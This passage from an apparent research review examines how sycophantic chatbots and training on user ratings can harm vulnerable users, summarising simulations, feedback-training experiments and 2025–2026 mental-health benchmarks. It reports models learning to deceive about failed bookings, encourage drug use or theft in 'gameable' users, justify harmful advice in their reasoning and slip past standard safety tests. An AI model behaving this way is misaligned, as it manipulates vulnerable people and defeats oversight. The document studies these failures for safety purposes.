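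An impartial chatbot reports misleading evidence 40% of the time, so users rarely get that far. A sycophantic one picks evidence that supports the opinion the user just voiced, which it can always do if it can invent evidence. If it can only report real evidence, it can still support a false opinion whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence is misleading, which happens $1-0.6^2=64\%$ of the time. Each misleading report makes the user more likely to voice the false opinion again, and the chatbot then looks for more evidence to support it.

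In simulations of 100 rounds, half of the users spiraled with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, while almost none did with an impartial one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so the feedback between user and chatbot mattered as well as the false information. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic each reduced the number of spirals, but neither eliminated them.

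The simulated users started out undecided. The table uses the same probabilities to show how many would eventually spiral if they started with other beliefs and the conversation could go on indefinitely. Both sycophantic chatbots are sycophantic in every reply.

| Initial belief in the falsehood | Impartial | Sycophantic, true facts only | Sycophantic, can invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
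| 50% | 0.8% | 15% | 50% |
| 77% | 2.6% | 57% | 97% |

Sycophancy is disastrous for users who already lean toward the falsehood, but it makes almost no difference to users who are fairly sure of the truth, because the chatbot mostly agrees with their correct opinion. An average over all users would therefore depend mainly on how many already leaned toward the falsehood. This pattern resembles Sheffield's account, in which chatbots mostly harm people who are beginning to form a delusion.

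The model shows that sycophancy could cause spirals, but not how often it does. The users in the model hear only from the chatbot, whereas most people have friends or colleagues who would contradict them. The modeled users also treat every report as new evidence, though a real chatbot often repeats itself. A manic episode also involves changes in sleep, energy and judgment, not just wrong conclusions.

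### What study would settle it

Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause illness. But a company with a safer version could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users first and to the rest a year later. Nobody would get a worse assistant than they already had, and any difference in illness between the halves during that year would be due to the update.

The study would have to count hospital admissions and deaths as well as signs of crisis in conversations, because a new version may change what people tell the assistant without changing how well they are. Researchers would need users' consent to link their accounts to health records, and few people with paranoid delusions would give it. If psychosis begins in 25 of every 100,000 people a year, a one-year study would need about 190,000 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an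 update that halved the number of new cases. If the update prevented only a tenth of new cases, the study would need about 6 million users in each half, and only the largest companies have that many.

This design would show whether one version is more harmful than another, which a developer needs to know when choosing a training method. It would not show whether people would be better off with no assistant. To test that, researchers could recruit people at high risk of psychosis who already use chatbots heavily and randomly offer half of them help to cut down. This trial would need fewer participants because a much larger share of them would fall ill.

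*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over days or weeks, so researchers should follow how conversations develop instead of testing single replies. In a smaller study, people at high risk could agree to share their chats and record their sleep and symptoms every day. Researchers could then see whether the sleeplessness and strange ideas began before or after the heavy use, and whether the user or the chatbot first suggested each idea. Even then, something else, such as a bereavement, could have caused both the heavy use and the illness.

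OpenAI could use data it may already have to compare how often conversations showed signs of delusion before, during and after the few days in April 2025 when its most sycophantic update was in use. A sharp rise and fall would be good evidence that sycophancy makes delusional conversations more common. Finding no such change would be less informative, since the Danish student's illness took eight weeks to develop.

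## Does training on user feedback teach assistants to harm vulnerable users?

User ratings are one likely source of sycophancy, which may make delusions worse. People with delusions may reward agreement, and someone in a suicidal crisis may press thumbs-down when the assistant suggests calling a helpline. A company that trains on these ratings teaches the assistant to confirm delusions and to stop mentioning the helpline.

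Such ratings can matter even though they are rare, because the assistant can respond differently to different people. They would be too rare to matter if it had to treat everyone alike.

### Why rarity offers little protection

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_0$, training in a single context $x$ tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

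The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training goal equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the goal is highest only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

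The formula doesn't depend on how often a context occurs, so a model that can tell contexts apart does best by optimizing for each one separately, even the rare ones.

Take two possible replies to a user with a delusion. The starting model gives a harmful one 1% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. If the harmful reply earns 2 points more reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies its odds by $e^{4}\approx55$, and its probability rises to

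$$\frac{0.01\,e^{4}}{0.01\,e^{4}+0.99}\approx0.36$$

or 36%. Now let 2% of users have the delusion, and let the harmful reply earn 2 points less than the safe one with everybody else.

| Chance of the harmful reply | Deluded users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After training, if the model recognizes deluded users | 36% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
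| After training, if it cannot | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If the model recognizes the deluded users, harmful replies become less common overall, even though deluded users get them 36 times as often as before. A company that tracked only the overall rate would record an improvement.

Rarity does protect vulnerable users whom the model can't recognize, as the last row shows. But the model will often have a partial cue, such as a writing style that is more common among vulnerable users. In the example, the harmful reply scores higher on average once more than half of the people who show the cue are deluded, so the cue would have to be 49 times as common among deluded users as among others. Most people hardly mind a little flattery, though. If the harmful reply lost only 0.1 points with other users, it would score higher on average once about 5% of the people with the cue were deluded, and the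 cue would only have to be 2.5 times as common among deluded users as among others.

The rarity of vulnerable users also protects them when data is scarce, because training can't reward a harmful reply that the model never gives them. If 7 in 10,000 conversations show signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 10,000 contains about seven, and a harmful reply that the model gives 1% of the time would probably not appear in any of them. A sample of 10 million would contain about 70 such replies. This protection depends on the number of these conversations in the sample, not their share, and the largest companies have enough data for these replies to appear.

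### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from single replies marked good or bad.

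In each round of training, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on both, and began the next round with the updated model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 conversation openings, so none was repeated during training. The experiments used four settings.

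| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drinking, theft or violence | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
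| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The model mostly behaved well before training, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked whether to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

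The team then made most of the therapy users respond better to good advice. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model could use almost any cue to tell them apart. When the notes said only that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned the harmful behavior faster than when the notes called gameable users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious. With no notes and only faint hints in the user's messages, the model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message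 but did so easily after two. When the opening messages were identical and only the users' responses differed, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. If gameable users had been rare, a model this unsure would probably have behaved harmfully less often.

Standard tests missed nearly all of this harmful behavior. The team ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The test questions didn't contain the cue that set off the behavior. A developer could add signs of gullibility to the questions, but probably wouldn't think to add a favorite color.

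Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the team told the model to write out its reasons before replying, the model nearly always argued that its harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, it planned to tell a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days that he needed a small dose to get through the work week. Training had not involved written reasoning, so the model had not learned these justifications from direct reward.

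### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added examples from two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless answers to the training data. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting it barely helped, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The formula for the best policy suggests this happened because the safety examples and the conversations with gameable users were different contexts, and rewarding good behavior in one need not change which behavior is rewarded in the other.

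The researchers next had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto any in which the model had behaved harmfully. They compared four versions of this veto: a simple instruction, a longer one based on written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the negative examples were not additive when the two were combined.

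Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. If the slightly more encouraging of two acceptable replies always gets the better rating, the model learns to be more encouraging and can go past the point where the judge would object. In booking help, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often didn't object to this, despite instructions explaining that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

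Removing the worst examples may not make user feedback safe for training, because borderline cases remain. Dropping every rating from users whose feedback can be gamed would remove those cases too, but the company would have to identify these users first.

No real person rated anything in the experiment, and some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful advice were always pleased with the result, at least at first. Most conversations were very short. When the team tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much further. Ratings were also the main source of reward, whereas a company would combine them with other signals. The results therefore show that targeting can happen, but not how often it would.

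The team repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior again increased sharply. A different training algorithm produced similar results, but more slowly. Larger models might recognize vulnerable users more easily, but they might also have more robust safety training, so it is hard to predict how today's assistants would compare.

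Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from real people, a study in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. But paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users in one respect. The model usually knows nothing about the evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, while a user's messages and history reveal what that user will fall for.

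### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 is the best-known case of training on user feedback causing problems in a real product. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and given it fresher data. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

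Giving user ratings a small weight in training could be safe for most users and dangerous for a few. Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point worse than a frank one on the main signal, but typical users rate it 0.5 points better and deluded users rate it 4 points better. If the rating counts half as much as the main signal, the flattering reply scores 0.75 points lower overall than the frank one with typical users, but 1 point higher with deluded users. A developer who chose the weight by looking at typical conversations would not notice the problem.

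Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

The case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. There is also no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users. It flattered people widely enough that OpenAI noticed within days, whereas a model that flattered only 2% of its users could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

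### Meta's experiments with user signals

Meta has published more direct tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when people would leave a heart emoji, which the researchers call a "love" reaction, on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies receive one. They used the model's predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions in an A/B test, each on at least a million prompts.

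| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. At the highest training weight on love reactions, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A cheerful farewell is harmless after a request for a recipe, but it could be dangerous for someone who has just hinted at despair and needs to be asked about it. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where isolated users are probably common.

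The love model also gave low scores to some correct refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. But they applied the safety reward only to replies to people trying to get harmful answers, and used the love reward for replies to prompts from everyday use. A lonely or deluded user isn't trying to trick the assistant, so their conversation would more likely have come under the love reward.

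In one of their examples, however, a user says that the day is going badly, and the love model ranked a reply that offered encouragement and a list of places to get help above one that asked what was wrong. So users may not always mark down a referral. Companies could use their own data to find out how people in an acute crisis rate one.

Nie and colleagues did not use predicted user reactions as a direct reward for Meta's character chatbots, for several reasons. Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scores long answers higher than useful questions. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of positive ratings varies between kinds of conversation, so the model's score can reflect the topic instead of the quality of the reply. The model also gives too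 much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed. If a manic episode has made the user elated, this bias could give almost any reply a high score.

The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model beat the previous one in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. Engagement per active user also fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to satisfy people. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65%. This limits how far training can exploit the reward overall, but it does little to protect a small group of users. If the assistant changed its replies to only 2% of users, the overall win rate would rise by at most one percentage point.

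The team uses the predictions only to help choose training examples, which is gentler than direct reinforcement learning, but the effects can build up. If 1% of the model's replies are harmful and a harmful reply always scores highest, picking the best of four would make about 4% of the chosen replies harmful. If the model learned to reproduce that share and the process were repeated, the share would reach 15% after the second round and 47% after the third.

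Fixing the reward may not be enough either. When the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the assistant still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier replies in the conversations. Validation could spread in the same way if a company trains on conversations that already contain a lot of it.

### How Claude's users rated distorting conversations

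The largest study of what users approve of comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with Claude's, or hand important personal decisions over to Claude. They assessed the potential for this "disempowerment" because they could rarely see what happened afterwards.

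About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to replace the user's moral judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to lead the user to hand decisions to Claude. About 1 in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis, and the risk of disempowerment rose with vulnerability. False beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom from invented facts. In some conversations, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" in response to claims of surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies. Most users asked for this kind of validation and built on it.

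The team also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the rest. According to Anthropic's summary, ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or on its plans and scripts, and some people wrote that they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them kept giving good ratings.

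A company could therefore learn about some harms by waiting before it asks for a rating. A week after Claude drafted a breakup message, for example, the user might say they regret sending it. Waiting would help less with users who have delusions, because they may still be grateful for the reply that misled them.

The comparison is imperfect because software development is the most common use of Claude, and people may lower the average rating by pressing thumbs-down when code fails. Conversations about relationships might therefore get more thumbs-ups than average whether or not Claude distorts anything. A fairer test would compare distorting and sensible replies to the same kind of question. People who rate conversations are also unusual, and they tend to rate those that went especially well or badly.

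Sharma and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing a reward model on artificial prompts. Although its developers had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it did not reliably discourage disempowering replies and sometimes scored them above less disempowering ones. Replacing users' ratings with an ordinary reward model may therefore remove only part of the problem.

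The company studies support the first half of the mechanism by showing that ratings can favor flattery, premature goodbyes and false beliefs. They provide much less evidence for the second half, in which training teaches an assistant to single out the people who reward such replies. A test would compare how an assistant treats vulnerable users and other users who ask the same thing, before and after training on their ratings.

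### What users know that judges miss

User feedback is hard to replace because users know things that nobody else does. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found reasons to distrust the comments people make during conversations, such as "great job" or a request to fix a mistake. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for going along with improper requests. Using the content of complaints to improve a model's answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. But refusals were about as common before complaints as before other messages, so people didn't seem to punish refusals in general.

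In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They asked two models to improve replies from real conversations, with or without the user's complaint. With the complaint, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70%, and the smaller one in 53%, up from 26%.

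The team then looked at cases where only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge preferred that reply 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In a test with planted errors, a model acting as judge was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix without help, but 72% of the time about errors it could fix only when told about them. Such a judge can't fully replace users, because it tends to miss the same problems as the assistant.

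These findings don't show that training on thumbs-up ratings from vulnerable users is any safer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise and used only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, about half of those they checked. That excludes much of what matters to a vulnerable user, such as having already called the helpline and waited an hour for an answer. For the real conversations, a human annotator and the AI judge agreed only weakly about whether a reply had fixed the problem.

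Still, written feedback carries information that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not. A thumbs-down from someone in crisis could mean that the assistant brushed them off or that it suggested help they didn't want, and training on the rating alone treats both the same way. A written complaint would let a clinician tell the two apart before the company trained on either. Even then, a person with a delusion may sincerely complain that the assistant was wrong to doubt them.

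## How do current assistants treat vulnerable users?

Assistants differ widely in how they treat vulnerable users. In tests published in 2026, the best assistants almost never went along with a simulated user's delusion, while others did so in more than half of their replies.

In most of these tests, one language model plays the user and another, the judge, scores the assistant's replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early example, psychosis-bench. A clinician wrote the user's side of 16 conversations, in which a delusion grows over 12 messages until the user proposes to act on it. Eight models replied, and the judge scored each reply from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or elaborates on it). The average score was 0.91. The models suggested outside help in only 37% of the replies that called for it, and they did worse when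 the user hinted at a delusion than when the user stated it openly.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average, 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst, 1.34. GPT-5 averaged 0.42 but scored 1.78 in its worst scenario, where the user hinted at a delusion about hidden connections.

### The same distress, with and without a delusion

To measure how much worse an assistant treats vulnerable users, researchers need pairs of users who differ only in their vulnerability. *Lost in Delusion* comes closest. The team drew on 40 reported cases to invent 30 characters, and wrote two versions of each, one distressed and the other equally distressed but also deluded. Six models took part in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each. In the last four turns, the user talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else.

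Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53–61%. All six scored below 6% with the users who were only distressed, but those users had no delusion to support, so that comparison exaggerates the gap.

Comparing how often the models suggested getting help is fairer. In the last four turns, the small model OLMo-3-7B suggested help in 37% of its replies to distressed users and 8% of its replies to deluded ones. When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, every model, including OLMo, recognized the deluded users' distress, rating it as moderate in at least 88% of these turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often to deluded users than to the other users.

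*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of vulnerability. Its simulated users had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or an insecure attachment style, and each had one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or having a false belief confirmed. Each of nine chatbots had three conversations with each of the 30 resulting users, 810 in all, and a judge scored the chatbots' behavior from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

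Scores (lower is safer) were highest for simulated users with mania and psychosis and lowest for those with OCD. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly safer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Grok behaved much like the other chatbots with OCD users but was far more dangerous with manic users. A test without manic users would therefore have missed most of the difference between Grok and the others.

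These simulated users were more difficult than typical patients because they were instructed to steer the chatbot toward a failure. The scores therefore measure how chatbots behave under pressure, and failures are probably less common in ordinary use.

### How risk builds up

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with mania and psychosis. At least one reply before the last turn scored 7 or higher in 518 of the 720 conversations with the eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 2 of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

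The team then replaced the first of these replies with a safer one and let the conversation continue. This had a small but lasting effect, and the chatbot's replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, also studied the user's side of the conversation. They selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences, and matched them with people who discussed subjects such as cooking or engineering. A language model imitated each person's style from five of their posts. These simulated users had 3,500 conversations of 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models. A classifier scored the language from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to posts about delusions.

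With GPT-5, scores averaged 0.75 in the vulnerable group and 0.37 in the comparison group. More importantly, scores rose during the vulnerable group's conversations and fell slightly during the comparison group's. Both open models showed the same pattern.

Some of the rise could come from the simulation, since a model told to imitate a paranoid person may become more paranoid the longer it talks. But when the researchers gave the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply, the scores fell. The chatbot's replies therefore affected how the conversation developed, at least with simulated users.

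### Real chat histories

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs from the earlier study of delusional spirals instead of simulated users. The 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, came from 18 people's logs. After each user message, the model under test wrote its own reply to the real conversation up to that point. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviors. The table shows how often five of the models showed three of these behaviors, in excerpts where the original chatbot had done the same.

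| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 72% | 37% |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

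GPT-5.4 was less safe when given longer message histories. When the researchers included another 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that did not discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Some of these replies may have been fine, since an assistant need not repeat the same advice in every message. But the rise suggests that tests with short histories miss some of the danger to heavy users.

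### Suicidal users and companion apps

Companion apps do much worse than most general assistants. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested both in the versions the public uses. Six simulated users, aged 13 to 68, each had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot while thinking about suicide and ten more while planning it, for a total of 960. A judge counted "red flags", such as validating harmful beliefs, taking the place of professional care or encouraging the plan. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five red flags.

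| Chatbot | All conversations | Stage with the higher share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 43% |
| Replika | 77% | 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 100% |

Three characters on Character.AI scored between 85% and 93%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better when the user was planning suicide than when the user was only thinking about it, perhaps because the danger was more obvious. Grok and the companion apps did worse. In one conversation, a simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika wished her a peaceful night.

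Whether Grok or Replika looks better depends on the stage and the statistic used to compare them. Both averaged 12.0 red flags per conversation overall, but at the worse stage, when users were planning suicide, Grok averaged 15.1 and Replika 18.0. However, Grok had more conversations with at least five flags.

Averages also hide differences between users. Character.AI's "best friend" character averaged about 16 red flags overall but 31 with the widow when she was planning suicide. The four general assistants averaged 5.0 overall and 7.7 with the widow at the same stage, so their overall average better reflected how they treated the user they served worst.

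A chatbot could recognize a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations but gave harmful replies in most of them. In one, it told a widow that her wish not to wake up was honest and offered to keep her company at three in the morning.

### What clinician-guided training achieved

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on an attempt to fix these problems. More than 170 clinicians helped with its October 2025 update to GPT-5 by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on the guidelines. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on new tests of mental health emergencies and emotional reliance, and OpenAI's announcement adds a test on suicide. Each test had more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automatic grader checked the replies.

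| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

The size of the improvement depends on who measured it and how. The next table shows how much unsatisfactory replies fell on these tests, in OpenAI's estimates for real use, and in clinicians' ratings. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version.

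| Type of conversation | Hard tests | Real use | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |

The hard tests may show such large gains partly because OpenAI built the two new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually do better on the old model's worst cases, even if it has its own weaknesses elsewhere. DelusionEval suggests how much selection can matter. The original chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had shown delusion-related behavior in 86% of the replies that Moore and colleagues scored. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50%. The original product's memory and hidden instructions could also explain some of this gap.

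The clinicians' ratings don't depend on the automatic grader, but the 71–77% agreement between clinicians is modest. If half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. So even though the grader rated 97.6% of the replies as consistent with OpenAI's guidelines, a randomly chosen clinician might still object to many of them.

Independent results, including GPT-5.4's scores on DelusionEval and GPT-5.5's in *Lost in Delusion*, support the claim that OpenAI's models have improved. They can't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work, because OpenAI changed many other things between versions. OpenAI reports that its updated models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4 doing worse on longer histories. OpenAI's models may have become worse at handling long conversations since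 2025, or the two tests may count different things as failures.

### Tests on teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI soon after OpenAI's update. It found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions in teenagers. Similarly, models in psychosis-bench did worse with hints than with open statements. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and rates one of the most popular as an unacceptable risk.

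In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 with what it called stronger protections. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Its testers used parent-linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds and unlinked accounts for 17-year-olds, before and after the launch. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas.

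Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to alert them if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like a friend, and help with learning instead of just doing the homework. In the tests, the chatbot did not behave very differently from the previous version in any of these ways. OpenAI says it put teenagers' safety first and designed the product to encourage support from people in their lives.

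Common Sense Media's risk rating is compatible with OpenAI's high scores. OpenAI's tests measure whether single replies follow its guidelines, while Common Sense Media judged a whole product, including whether a parent gets an alert. The rating also doesn't measure how often the product would fail a teenager in crisis.

### How reliable the tests are

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked their judge most thoroughly. They asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of the exchanges. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a doctor's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but the doctors often disagreed. The team also found that models scored their own replies about 0.9 points more leniently than other models did. The main judges did not score their own replies, but Claude models played the users and judged Claude Sonnet 4.5.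 When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90, still the lowest of any chatbot.

The accuracy of other judges is less certain. The one in DelusionEval agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, and its cutoffs are set to limit false alarms, so it probably misses some harmful replies. Liao and colleagues had six experts review their definitions of harmful behavior, but the experts didn't check how the judge applied them. Judging errors could easily change the order of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in that study, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 83%.

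Real chat histories and simulated users have opposite weaknesses. DelusionEval uses real users' chats, but those users can't respond to the new reply, and the model joins a conversation that another chatbot has already handled badly. A safer assistant might have kept the conversation from reaching that point. Simulated users do respond, and the doctors found 80% of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated messages plausible or better, though real patients might still react differently.

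Most of the conversations were also far too short. In the main experiments, the simulated users' conversations lasted at most 34 turns, and a typical one in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit lasted 8. The people in the study of delusional spirals had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each. Except for Liao and colleagues and Common Sense Media, the outside researchers mostly tested models through developers' interfaces, without the memory that the public versions use. The results could look better or worse than real use, because ChatGPT's memory may reinforce a delusion, but ChatGPT also redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models.

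### From fewer bad replies to fewer people harmed

A lower failure rate on a test need not reduce harm by the same proportion, partly because the test's mix of cases may differ from that in real use. Suppose half the conversations in a test involve an obvious crisis and half a subtle one, and an assistant fails in 20% of each. An update cuts failures in obvious crises to 2% and leaves the rate in subtle ones unchanged. The failure rate on the test falls from 20% to 11%. If 90% of real crises are subtle, the rate in real use falls only to 18.2%.

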